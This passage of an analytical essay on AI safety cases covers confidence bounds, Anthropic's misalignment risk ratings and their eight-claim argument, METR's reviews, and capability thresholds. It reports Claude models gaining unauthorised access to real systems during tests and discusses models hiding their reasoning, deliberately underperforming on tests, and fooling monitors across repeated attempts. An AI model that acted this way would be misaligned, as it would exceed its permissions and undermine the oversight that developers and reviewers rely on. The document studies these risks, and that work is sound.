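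The results give some reason to doubt the panel's estimates. Seven of the eight fall between 62% and 73%, although the defeaters range from undisclosed attacks to evaluators who choose easy tests under commercial pressure. (The exception, at 19%, was that a scheming model could hide its abilities despite fine-tuning.) The differences among the seven are not much larger than the variation between runs, so these estimates may reflect a general sense that each worry sounded plausible. The panel's good calibration on Metaculus does not remove this doubt, because Barrett and colleagues could check those questions against definite answers, and nobody has yet checked the panel's answers about the defeaters. They call their findings preliminary and expect developers to use human experts for now, perhaps with help from models.

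### When doubt outweighs the claimed failure rate

Some safety cases claim a probability of failure instead of claiming outright that a system is safe. The reader then has to combine that probability with the confidence in it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives a cautious way to do this.

Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that the probability of failure is at most y. If the expert is right, the system fails with probability at most y, which contributes (1 − x) × y to the total. If the expert is wrong, which has probability x, we know nothing about the system and assume the worst, that it is certain to fail. This contributes x. The overall probability of failure is therefore at most

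x + (1 − x) × y = x + y − xy.

Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a safeguard fails at most once in 10,000 attempts, so the doubt x is 0.01 and the claimed rate y is 0.0001. The limit is 0.01 + 0.0001 − 0.000001 = 0.010099, or about 1 in 100. That is about a hundred times the claimed rate, and doubt about the claim accounts for 99% of it. As with the X-ray supplier's figure, better evidence for the claim would help more than a lower claimed rate. To show a failure rate near 1 in 10,000 in this way, the expert's doubt would also have to be about 1 in 10,000, and few people could honestly claim to be that sure about a new AI system.

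Making a weaker claim may therefore be worthwhile. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an assessor who is 90% confident in a demanding claim might, with some extra modelling, become 99% confident in a less demanding one. If the first claim is a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 and the second is at most 1 in 100, the limits are about 0.101 and 0.020. The weaker claim gives a limit about five times lower because the assessor's doubt falls from 10% to 1%.

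Critics can reasonably say that assuming certain failure is too pessimistic. The average in the earlier X-ray example used a much milder assumption, a miss rate of 1 in 20 if the supplier was wrong. If the same 1 in 20 applied to the safeguard, the overall figure would be about 6 in 10,000. But someone would then have to justify the 1 in 20. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) answers a similar complaint about a related family of methods by arguing that they can be only as pessimistic as the assessor's limited beliefs and evidence allow. An assessor who dislikes the answer can look for evidence that rules out the bad cases. Experience also favours some pessimism. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders of how badly wrong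 the assessment of a highly critical system can be.

### Whether to put numbers on confidence at all

Many safety specialists distrust quantitative methods. Barrett and colleagues report interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed these methods negatively and only one positively. Much of the case against the methods comes from two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway. Their 2016 paper, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such methods. The proposers had usually offered one example in which the answer looked plausible. Graydon and Holloway made small changes to these examples and got implausible answers from nine of the twelve methods. For the other three, they found no worked example suitable to adapt.

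In one kind of counterexample, a method's result hides a missing piece of evidence. Suppose a case has 20 sub-claims, one for each hazard, and the method averages their confidence levels. If 19 have 95% confidence and the last has 5%, the average is still about 90%. Such an average could have hidden the Nimrod's hazard H73.

Another exploits the writer's freedom to choose how finely to divide claims. Two sub-claims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the writer splits the first into ten smaller claims, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence about the system.

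In a third, Graydon and Holloway varied the confidence that a list of hazards was complete. When they lowered it from 99.9% to 0.01%, one method's estimate of confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Someone reading the 86.4% figure would hardly notice that the list was almost certainly incomplete.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these examples misuse the numbers. In Assurance 2.0, assessors calculate confidence only after they have judged the argument sound and dealt with its defeaters. They would never accept a sub-claim with 5% confidence as true, so they would not reach the calculation. The numbers only supplement the accepted argument and help assessors find its weaker parts. Bloomfield and Rushby also call the claim-splitting example contrived. A tenth of a test campaign justifies less confidence than the whole campaign, so an honest assessor would not give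 each part 95%.

This answers the extreme examples better than the moderate ones. An assessor might accept a sub-claim at 75% without much thought, and averaging it with 19 strong ones would still give 94%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their formulas for combining many sub-claims are not very sensitive to a single weak one, so a reader needs to see the lowest value as well as the combined one. The reply also leaves the hardest judgement, whether the argument is sound, to the people whose bias and haste caused trouble in the Nimrod case. Graydon and Holloway asked for controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone relies on such methods to release a critical system. The 2025 report offers a better theory and answers the counterexamples, but it provides no such experiments or studies.

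Still, avoiding numbers causes its own problems. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. They contrast this with the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

Their new method uses different formulas for different relationships between the sub-claims. The case where separate lines of argument support the same claim is especially important for AI, because it allows confidence to rise as evidence accumulates. Suppose that testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, which could become dangerous if a fault activated it, and that an automatic analysis of the code gives 90% confidence in the same claim. If the two lines of argument fail independently, the probability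 that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so together they justify 99.5% confidence.

The combined figure depends on the two lines being independent. If the assessor is only 90% confident that they are different enough, the method multiplies 99.5% by 0.9 and gives about 89.5%, less than testing alone gave. It would be odd to trust a claim less because a second analysis also supported it. When the overlap is unknown, Bloomfield and Rushby's more conservative formula takes the higher of the two lines' individual figures, 95%, which seems more sensible here.

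The seven-day fragment could use this approach for its weakest claim. Barrett and colleagues mention two sources for detecting attacks: automated analysis of dark-web chat groups, and threat reports that companies' security teams share. If each justified 60% confidence and they failed independently, together they would justify 84%. An attacker who tells nobody and moves quietly through company networks would evade both, so the real gain is probably smaller. Tests of the model have a similar weakness. A model could deliberately underperform in both an automated test and an experiment with human users, in which case two reassuring results would count for little more than one.

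### What executives should see

The people who decide on deployment may have little time and no technical background. Barrett and colleagues advise against giving them only the final number. They recommend a diagram with at least four separate ratings: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the calculated confidence. A high rating for agreement should mean that reviewers with different incentives, including regulators or their delegates, have examined the case thoroughly. In the paper's mock-up for the cyber case, the calculated confidence is low, and Barrett and colleagues expect an executive to ask why. An executive who saw only an average of the four ratings would be less likely to ask.

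A short text should accompany the diagram and define its terms. For instance, "unacceptable risk" could be defined as a probability above a stated level of losing more than a stated sum. The paper also advises stating risks negatively. A 90% chance that nothing will go wrong sounds more comfortable than a 10% chance that something will, and in medicine, patients are more likely to accept a treatment described the first way.

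They would also like to show executives a curve of how probable different amounts of harm are, since "a 10% risk" does not distinguish a small loss from a disaster. They admit that their analysis could not produce this curve, because they calculated confidence in an argument and did not estimate the distribution of losses. Without that estimate, a curve would look precise to executives but have no measurements behind it.

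The four ratings also leave out the most useful fact in the example, that attacks have gone undetected for weeks. An executive who sees "confidence: low" could ask for more testing of the model, when the weak point is the monitoring. The diagram would be more useful if it showed the largest unresolved defeater and what would happen if it proved true.

Barrett and colleagues want developers to test these displays before relying on them. They suggest randomised trials with different audiences, along with focus groups or usability studies, and would keep the designers out of the feedback sessions. A display passes if an executive can understand its main message and key figures without other material, and reach an informed decision. The study reports no such trial of its own diagrams, so its layout advice is reasonable but still needs testing.

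## Anthropic's misalignment rating: from very low to low

Barrett and colleagues wanted executives to see several ratings and a short explanation, but readers of a long risk report often remember only one rating. Anthropic gives such a rating for misalignment, in which an AI system acts on goals or tendencies its developers did not intend. In three rounds of reports between October 2025 and April 2026, the company rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "very low", with small qualifications. In August 2026 it raised the rating to "low". The change drew more outside discussion than anything else in the 186-page report, although it is hard to say exactly what it means.

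### Ten months of ratings

| Report | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first of these assessments, written as practice for obligations the company expected to take on later. Bowman, the lead author, recalls in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), that it took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. He also warned that models of the time could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them.

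The pilot's three main claims were that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. The first two are inability arguments, and the first was out of date by February. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month described Claude Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at tasks that would take a human specialist hours. Anthropic now argued that the model could not hide dangerous goals from testers, and that limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning would make ambitious sabotage very difficult under monitoring.

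The February argument also relied on the record of earlier Claude models, which had been widely used without showing signs of coherent dangerous goals. Claude Opus 4.6 was similar to its immediate predecessor in training and ability. Anthropic acknowledged that this reasoning could not show in advance that all its future models would be safe, because it applies only when a new model is similar to a recent one with a good record.

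Two months later, Anthropic had a much stronger model, Mythos Preview. The company kept its main risk rating at "very low" but wrote that the risk was higher than before, and that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

### Likelihood or confidence

In August, Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". It chose "low" largely because of general uncertainty, which suggests that the change reflected lower confidence more than a higher estimate of the danger.

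A single rating makes it hard to separate lower confidence from a higher likelihood of harm. As with the X-ray supplier's claimed miss rate, an assessor who becomes less sure of a reassuring claim should also raise the overall probability of harm, even without learning anything bad about the system. The new rating can therefore reflect both changes, and a reader cannot tell how much each contributed. This matters in practice because a more dangerous model needs tighter limits on its use, while weaker evidence calls first for better tests and monitoring.

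The August report also covered more capable models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) notes that Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 heavily and considered it noticeably better than Mythos 5 for many internal tasks. According to the article, the company attributed the new rating to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. General uncertainty could still be the main reason, since an unexpected incident makes people less sure of their other conclusions. But someone who read only the article would probably conclude that Anthropic had found its models more dangerous.

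The definition of the risk also changed. The February assessment covered actions by a model inside an organisation that raise the risk of future "catastrophic outcomes", while the August assessment referred to "significantly harmful outcomes" instead. The broader category could by itself justify a higher rating, though Anthropic's claims about its safeguards still concerned catastrophic harm. To compare the two ratings, readers would need to know how the August models would have been rated under the February definition.

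### The argument of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August supports the rating with eight claims. The claims distinguish misalignment the company knows about from misalignment it may have missed. They also distinguish pervasive misalignment, which would appear in a wide range of situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in particular ones.

| Claim | Content |
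|---|---|
| 1 | Models probably lack strong covert capabilities |
| 2 | Known misalignment has low expected harm |
| 3 | Severe pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely |
| 4 | Severe context-dependent misalignment that nobody has noticed has low expected harm |
| 5 | Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from unnoticed pervasive misalignment |
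| 7 | The analysis of possible threats is sufficient |
| 8 | The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low |

Covert capabilities are abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. A model with strong covert capabilities could plan and carry out harmful actions without leaving evidence that testers or monitors would catch.

Anthropic considers eight pathways to harm, such as sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, or running copies of itself without authorisation. For misalignment that arises naturally and acts through these pathways, the risk is a sum of three terms, one each for known, unnoticed pervasive and unnoticed context-dependent misalignment. Each term is a product:

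risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do if unchecked × chance that safeguards fail to stop it.

The first factor is high for known misalignment, because Anthropic has already seen examples. The company therefore relies on the other two factors. It argues that the models in these examples were trying too hard to complete their tasks and had no catastrophic aim, and that safeguards would probably catch anything serious. For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic does not claim that the harm would be small, and it makes only a weak claim about safeguards. It relies almost entirely on Claim 3, that such misalignment very probably does not exist. For context-dependent misalignment, Claim 4 covers the first two factors together and Claim 5 covers the third.

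Claims 7 and 8 cover what these three terms leave out. Claim 7 is especially hard to support because, like any claim that a hazard list is complete, it depends on a careful search having found no other hazards.

This breakdown improves on a general statement that the models seem safe, because a critic can say which factor looks too low. However, Anthropic mostly rates the factors with words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", and there is no rule for multiplying them, so two readers could accept every claim and still reach overall risks that differ by a factor of a hundred.

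### How the claims depend on Claim 1

Much of the evidence for the other claims depends on Claim 1, even though Claim 1 is not a factor in the calculation. Anthropic has looked for severe misalignment and not found it, which is reassuring only if a misaligned model would probably have revealed its misalignment.

Claim 3 is an example of the problem. Anthropic supports it with four sub-claims based on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, an analysis of the training process, and the alignment assessment (a set of tests and investigations of the model's behaviour). The company judges that each makes unnoticed pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely". Drawing a stronger conclusion from several moderate pieces of evidence is reasonable if they are at least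 partly independent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor initially sees a 10% chance that a model is pervasively misaligned. Experience with very similar models would miss the problem 20% of the time, and so would the alignment assessment. If the two miss it independently, both miss it 4% of the time. After two reassuring results, the chance of misalignment is

(0.10 × 0.04) / (0.10 × 0.04 + 0.90) = 0.4%.

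Now suppose that both miss it in exactly the same cases, namely those in which the model is good at hiding. The second result then adds nothing, and the chance is

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) = 2.2%.

The risk is five times higher in the second calculation, although each piece of evidence is just as good as before. The other two sub-claims depend less on Claim 1, because they partly concern what training tends to produce. But the experiments with deliberately misaligned models reassured Anthropic partly because the misbehaviour was easy to notice, and a model with stronger covert capabilities might be harder to catch.

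The same premise affects the safeguards. Part of Claim 5 is that a harmful model would probably need several attempts, some of these would happen where monitors can see them, the monitors would detect at least one, and staff would then stop the harm. If monitors had an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt, ten attempts would all go undetected about 3% of the time. But a model that can fool the monitors once can probably do so again. If its skill reduced the chance of detection to 2% per attempt, all ten would go undetected about 82% of the time.

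Treating the factors as independent can therefore understate the total risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Claim 1 is false.

| | If Claim 1 is true (95%) | If Claim 1 is false (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of dangerous misalignment | 1% | 20% | 1.95% |
| Chance that safeguards fail | 10% | 80% | 13.5% |
| Chance of both | 0.1% | 16% | 0.9% |

Multiplying the averages in the first two rows gives 0.26%. The correct figure, in the last row, is more than three times as high, and about 89% of it comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is false. In the cyber-misuse case, overlap between failures lowered the risk, because one failed stage was enough to break the seven-day promise. Here a catastrophe requires several protections to fail together, so anything that makes them fail together raises the risk.

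It would be clearer if Anthropic published the risk under both assumptions, along with its confidence in Claim 1. A reader with much less confidence in that claim could then adjust the total without rebuilding the whole argument.

Anthropic lists four limitations. The first is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. The second is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would weaken the argument from earlier models. The third is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company thinks, and the fourth is that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. These limitations could defeat central parts of the argument, but the list doesn't show how much each one matters. It doesn't show which of them led to the change from "very low" to "low", or which would raise the rating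 to "moderate" if true. Anthropic also includes Claude's review of the assessment. This may catch mistakes in the reasoning, but a critic who doubted Claim 1 would have little reason to trust the review.

### The incidents of mid-2026

On 30 July, two weeks before its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A few days later, AISI reported a separate incident from its own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records of that incident when it published the risk report.

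In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both alignment problems before, so the incidents are mainly evidence about known misalignment and do not show that any model has a hidden long-term goal. They do count against Claim 2, because known tendencies caused real unauthorised actions. Anthropic also became less confident in its argument from deliberately misaligned models after a hacking incident that summer.

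A later discovery is more relevant to monitoring. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that its first search had covered about 141,000 test transcripts but missed a set from other tests that also had internet access. The missed transcripts included one more case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also gained access to a real system without permission. When Anthropic rated that model's risk "very low but not negligible" in February, this incident had already occurred and no one had recognised it.

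The model apparently needed no skill at hiding to escape notice, because the search had not included the right files. How reassuring it is that nobody has seen a certain kind of behaviour therefore depends on where people looked, as well as on whether models can hide it. Nimrod's safety record had a similar weakness, because the people relying on it had not accounted for earlier fuel leaks.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is encouraging given the size of the search, but four known incidents are a small test of the method. At the 95% level, finding all four is compatible with a search that misses about half of such incidents, because a search that catches only 47% of them would still find all four about 5%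 of the time (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05). All four also came from tests built by the same outside company, so a search that found one may have been more likely to find the rest. A better test would be to plant varied examples in the transcripts and count how many the search catches.

### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed these reports from the beginning, and its most detailed criticism was of the pilot. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft, a draft of its internal review, sample data from its alignment tests and other internal evidence. METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. It wanted to compare the answers with what employees believed, but managed to interview only one employee.

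The list still proved useful. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This matters because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts, which makes its reasoning less useful as evidence.

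METR agreed with the overall conclusion but recorded nine minor and three significant issues, down from seventeen and six in an earlier version. It called an issue significant if it created meaningful uncertainty about a claim without changing the report's main conclusion. The three were:

- A model might hide simple misaligned goals without writing about them in its reasoning, especially after training pressure on that reasoning.
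- Evaluation awareness might affect the alignment tests more than Anthropic allowed, because a model could learn to recognise tests without reasoning about them explicitly.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning training data.

The first two concern the ability to hide, which became Claim 1 in August 2026. METR still thought the risk was low because of experience with earlier models and the very limited capabilities of Opus 4. The second reason has since become much weaker, so METR's agreement in 2025 does not apply to Mythos 5, even though the reports are similar.

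The review also shows how loosely experts use rating words. METR agreed in the executive summary that catastrophic sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was "low", and later in the same document that the risk from internal use of Opus 4 was "very low". METR probably did not intend a difference, but ten months later people treated a change from "very low" to "low" as important.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR again had access to an unredacted report and other materials. It found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would help in places. It reviewed two versions of the report, from 11 February and 3 March, and expected the public version to be updated to match the later one.

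The outside check on the August misalignment rating was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They had been engaged before Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. During Anthropic's check before publication, METR made small changes to wording and method in response to comments but changed none of its conclusions.

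In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised the outcome as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. METR can consistently hold both positions, since a conclusion can be right even if the argument for it has gaps. However, reviewers who see only the report can mostly check whether its reasoning follows from its stated evidence. They cannot easily discover that the evidence is wrong, as METR did with the training pressure in 2025. Their agreement therefore deserves some weight, but less than the earlier agreement did, and it came just when Anthropic had become less certain. METR had much fuller access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, but that review concerned a different risk.

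### Two scales instead of one

Anthropic's February summary includes a better example of a rating. The company rated the risk that its models might help well-resourced groups develop new chemical or biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", which conveys both that the estimate is low and that the evidence behind it is weak. The misalignment rating in the same table, "very low but not negligible", described only the level of risk. Anthropic stated its confidence later, writing that its tests ruled out dangerous coherent goals "with high but not perfect confidence", but many readers will not read that far.

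The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has gone further and uses two separate scales. Mastrandrea and colleagues set them out in the panel's *Guidance Note for Lead Authors* (2010). The likelihood scale gives each expression a range of probabilities:

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
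| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and has no percentages. Authors choose a level by considering the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and how much experts agree. If they cannot estimate a probability, they can report confidence alone.

"Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" separates the two judgements, as this system does, but it doesn't define what range of probabilities "low" covers, or whether "substantial uncertainty" means conflicting evidence, little evidence or disagreement among experts. AI companies could not adopt the IPCC's likelihood scale unchanged, because "very unlikely" can mean a 9% chance, which would be alarming for a global catastrophe, and even the lowest category extends to 1%. A scale for catastrophic risk would need finer divisions at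 the bottom, perhaps one for each factor of ten.

### How readers interpret rating words

Experiments with the IPCC's terms suggest that defining words in a separate table is not enough. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009), 223 volunteers read sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probabilities they conveyed. Their estimates tended to be closer to 50% than the panel intended. The estimates also varied widely between volunteers, and the differences were related to political ideology and beliefs about climate change.

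Budescu and colleagues then repeated the work on a much larger scale in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), with 25 samples in 24 countries and materials in 17 languages. Some participants saw the verbal terms without numbers, as in IPCC reports, and could consult the conversion table. Others saw a numerical range beside each term. The first group again gave estimates too close to 50%. The second group's interpretations were closer to the official definitions, they distinguished better between terms, and speakers of different languages agreed more. The pattern was similar across the samples.

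If people treat "very low risk" in the same way, many will imagine a higher probability than the writer had in mind. How much difference they see between "very low" and "low" may also depend on what they already believe about AI. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments tested statements about climate, and Anthropic's ratings combine the probability of harm with its severity. Specialists may also read the words more consistently than the public does. But the IPCC's terms had official probability ranges. Without a range, readers have to guess what a word means, and the writer cannot show that they guessed wrongly.

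A company might worry that being open about uncertainty would make people trust it less. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, including a preregistered replication with a national sample and a field experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment, immigration and global warming. Some saw only the figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and others read a statement that the true number could be higher or lower.

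People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the decline came from verbal statements, while numerical ranges had little effect. Being honest about uncertainty by calling it "substantial" may therefore reduce trust more than giving a range.

This applies only partly to AI. An unemployment figure comes from a survey with a known method, whereas a company's estimate of catastrophic risk depends heavily on judgement. The company also profits from deploying the system, so readers might reasonably be more suspicious of its estimate. A risk report also shouldn't aim for as much trust as possible. If Anthropic's evidence became weaker between February and August, readers ought to trust its conclusion somewhat less.

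### Giving a range without false precision

The main argument against numbers is that nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe from misalignment. There are no past cases to count, and each factor in Anthropic's calculation is uncertain. If the company published "0.3%", journalists and officials might repeat the number without the assumptions behind it. Staff might also be tempted to adjust a few judgements until the result fell below an agreed limit. Words such as "low" at least show that the estimate is rough.

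This is a good argument against publishing a single precise figure, but it is less convincing against publishing a wide range. Someone who says that a risk is low enough to continue must have at least a vague idea of how large it could be, and a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe would presumably be too high. Writing down a range lets people who might disagree see that idea. The range can span a factor of ten or a hundred, and the writer can state that it comes from judgement.

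A more useful rating for August 2026 might have read, with invented numbers: "We put the probability of catastrophe over the next year between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, by expert judgement. In February our upper figure was 1 in 1,000. Our confidence has fallen from high to medium because recent incidents revealed gaps in our monitoring. If models can hide their intentions better than we think, the risk could be above this range." This takes four sentences instead of one word, but a board member could see what had changed and ask first about the monitoring.

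## Deciding when a capability threshold cannot be ruled out

A board that receives a risk range such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100" still has to decide what to do. AI developers try to make part of that decision in advance by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have committed to apply stronger safeguards. Tests often don't show clearly whether a model is above or below a threshold, so developers also need a default for models that may or may not have crossed it.

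Suppose a threshold concerns helping novices make a biological weapon. If novices using the model do well in a realistic trial, the model has crossed the threshold. If the model has only done well on a written quiz, the result doesn't settle whether it has crossed. A developer that waits for proof of crossing before applying safeguards puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is dangerous. A developer that applies safeguards unless it can rule out crossing takes on that burden itself, as is usual in safety cases. The two defaults lead to different decisions only when the evidence is inconclusive, which happens more often when tests are poor.

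### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic had to decide whether it could rule out a capability threshold when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Part of the evidence came from a controlled trial, which Anthropic later summarised in its February 2026 risk report. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, while those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. The second score was about 2.5 times the first, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times. Every participant's plan had critical failures.

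The model's central score was therefore below the threshold of 2.8 times the control score. But that threshold is 70%, which lies inside the model's margin of 50% to 76%. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, plus or minus 11 points, so its whole margin was well below 70%. These comparisons treat the control score as exact, which makes the margins look narrower than they are. Anthropic's decisions were consistent with these results, although it had other evidence too. It wrote that it was "no longer comfortable ruling out the need for ASL-3 safeguards" for Opus 4, but felt able to rule it out for Sonnet 4.

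AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was a stricter set of protections. It included classifiers that block dangerous material in requests and answers in real time, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, vetting of users who need an exemption, and controls against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system).

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and do tasks on its own virtual computer. A model met the company's threshold for "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but had chosen "a precautionary approach" and would treat it as High. The safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests,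 a fast classifier that flagged conversations about biology, a second model that examined them more closely, and action against accounts that broke the rules.

Anthropic said it could not rule out the danger, and OpenAI said it could not confirm it. Both statements mean that the company was unsure whether its model had a dangerous capability, so the safeguards are not proof that it did.

### The staff survey of February 2026

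Automated AI research has been harder to handle. If AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, other dangerous capabilities could arrive before developers and governments are ready for them. Anthropic's "very low" rating for automated research and development in February 2026 depended on the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace even the company's entry-level researchers.

Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 on one set of research tasks would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The model scored 0.613, so Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule out equivalence, although the score did not show that the model matched a researcher. The company therefore relied mainly on its survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level colleague within three months and with better tools around it.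 Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that this result gave little reassurance because the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would all have chosen it, so even a unanimous result could not support a rating of "very low". METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1% or letting staff write any percentage.

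Five of the 16 had first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had read only summaries of the conversations, and it warned that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR also criticised the survey's wording because a table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

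More broadly, it objected that ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could accelerate enormously even if humans still chose the direction of research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the months of public use since release, during which no credible reports had emerged of the model automating a field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. METR's agreement supports the rating in hindsight, but much of the evidence behind it did not exist when Anthropic released the model.

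### Tests that no longer give an upper bound

The underlying problem is that models now pass too many of the tests, and better surveys would not solve it. To rule out a dangerous ability, a tester needs an upper bound, meaning a level of difficulty that the model cannot reach. If the model passes every test, the tester has only a lower bound on its ability.

METR ran into this problem with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. The model still misread subtle instructions at times and made poor choices on an open-ended research task. But METR (2026) concluded that these tasks could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities, and that it would have to develop more hard tasks to set one from testing alone.

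This doesn't mean that the model had unlimited abilities or had crossed the threshold. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the failures it saw, the trend from earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic. A trend is a reasonable guide to the next model if progress continues as before, but it is less useful for judging whether progress has begun to accelerate.

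Outside evaluators also depend more on the developer once their own tests stop working. For the next model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

### Whether AI progress had doubled

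By August 2026, Anthropic was using a more exact threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, a model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if it determines that AI progress has accelerated dramatically, which requires two things:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research.
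- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

These conditions set different burdens of proof. Anthropic has to observe or expect the doubling itself, and failing to rule it out is not enough, but automation needs only to be a plausible cause.

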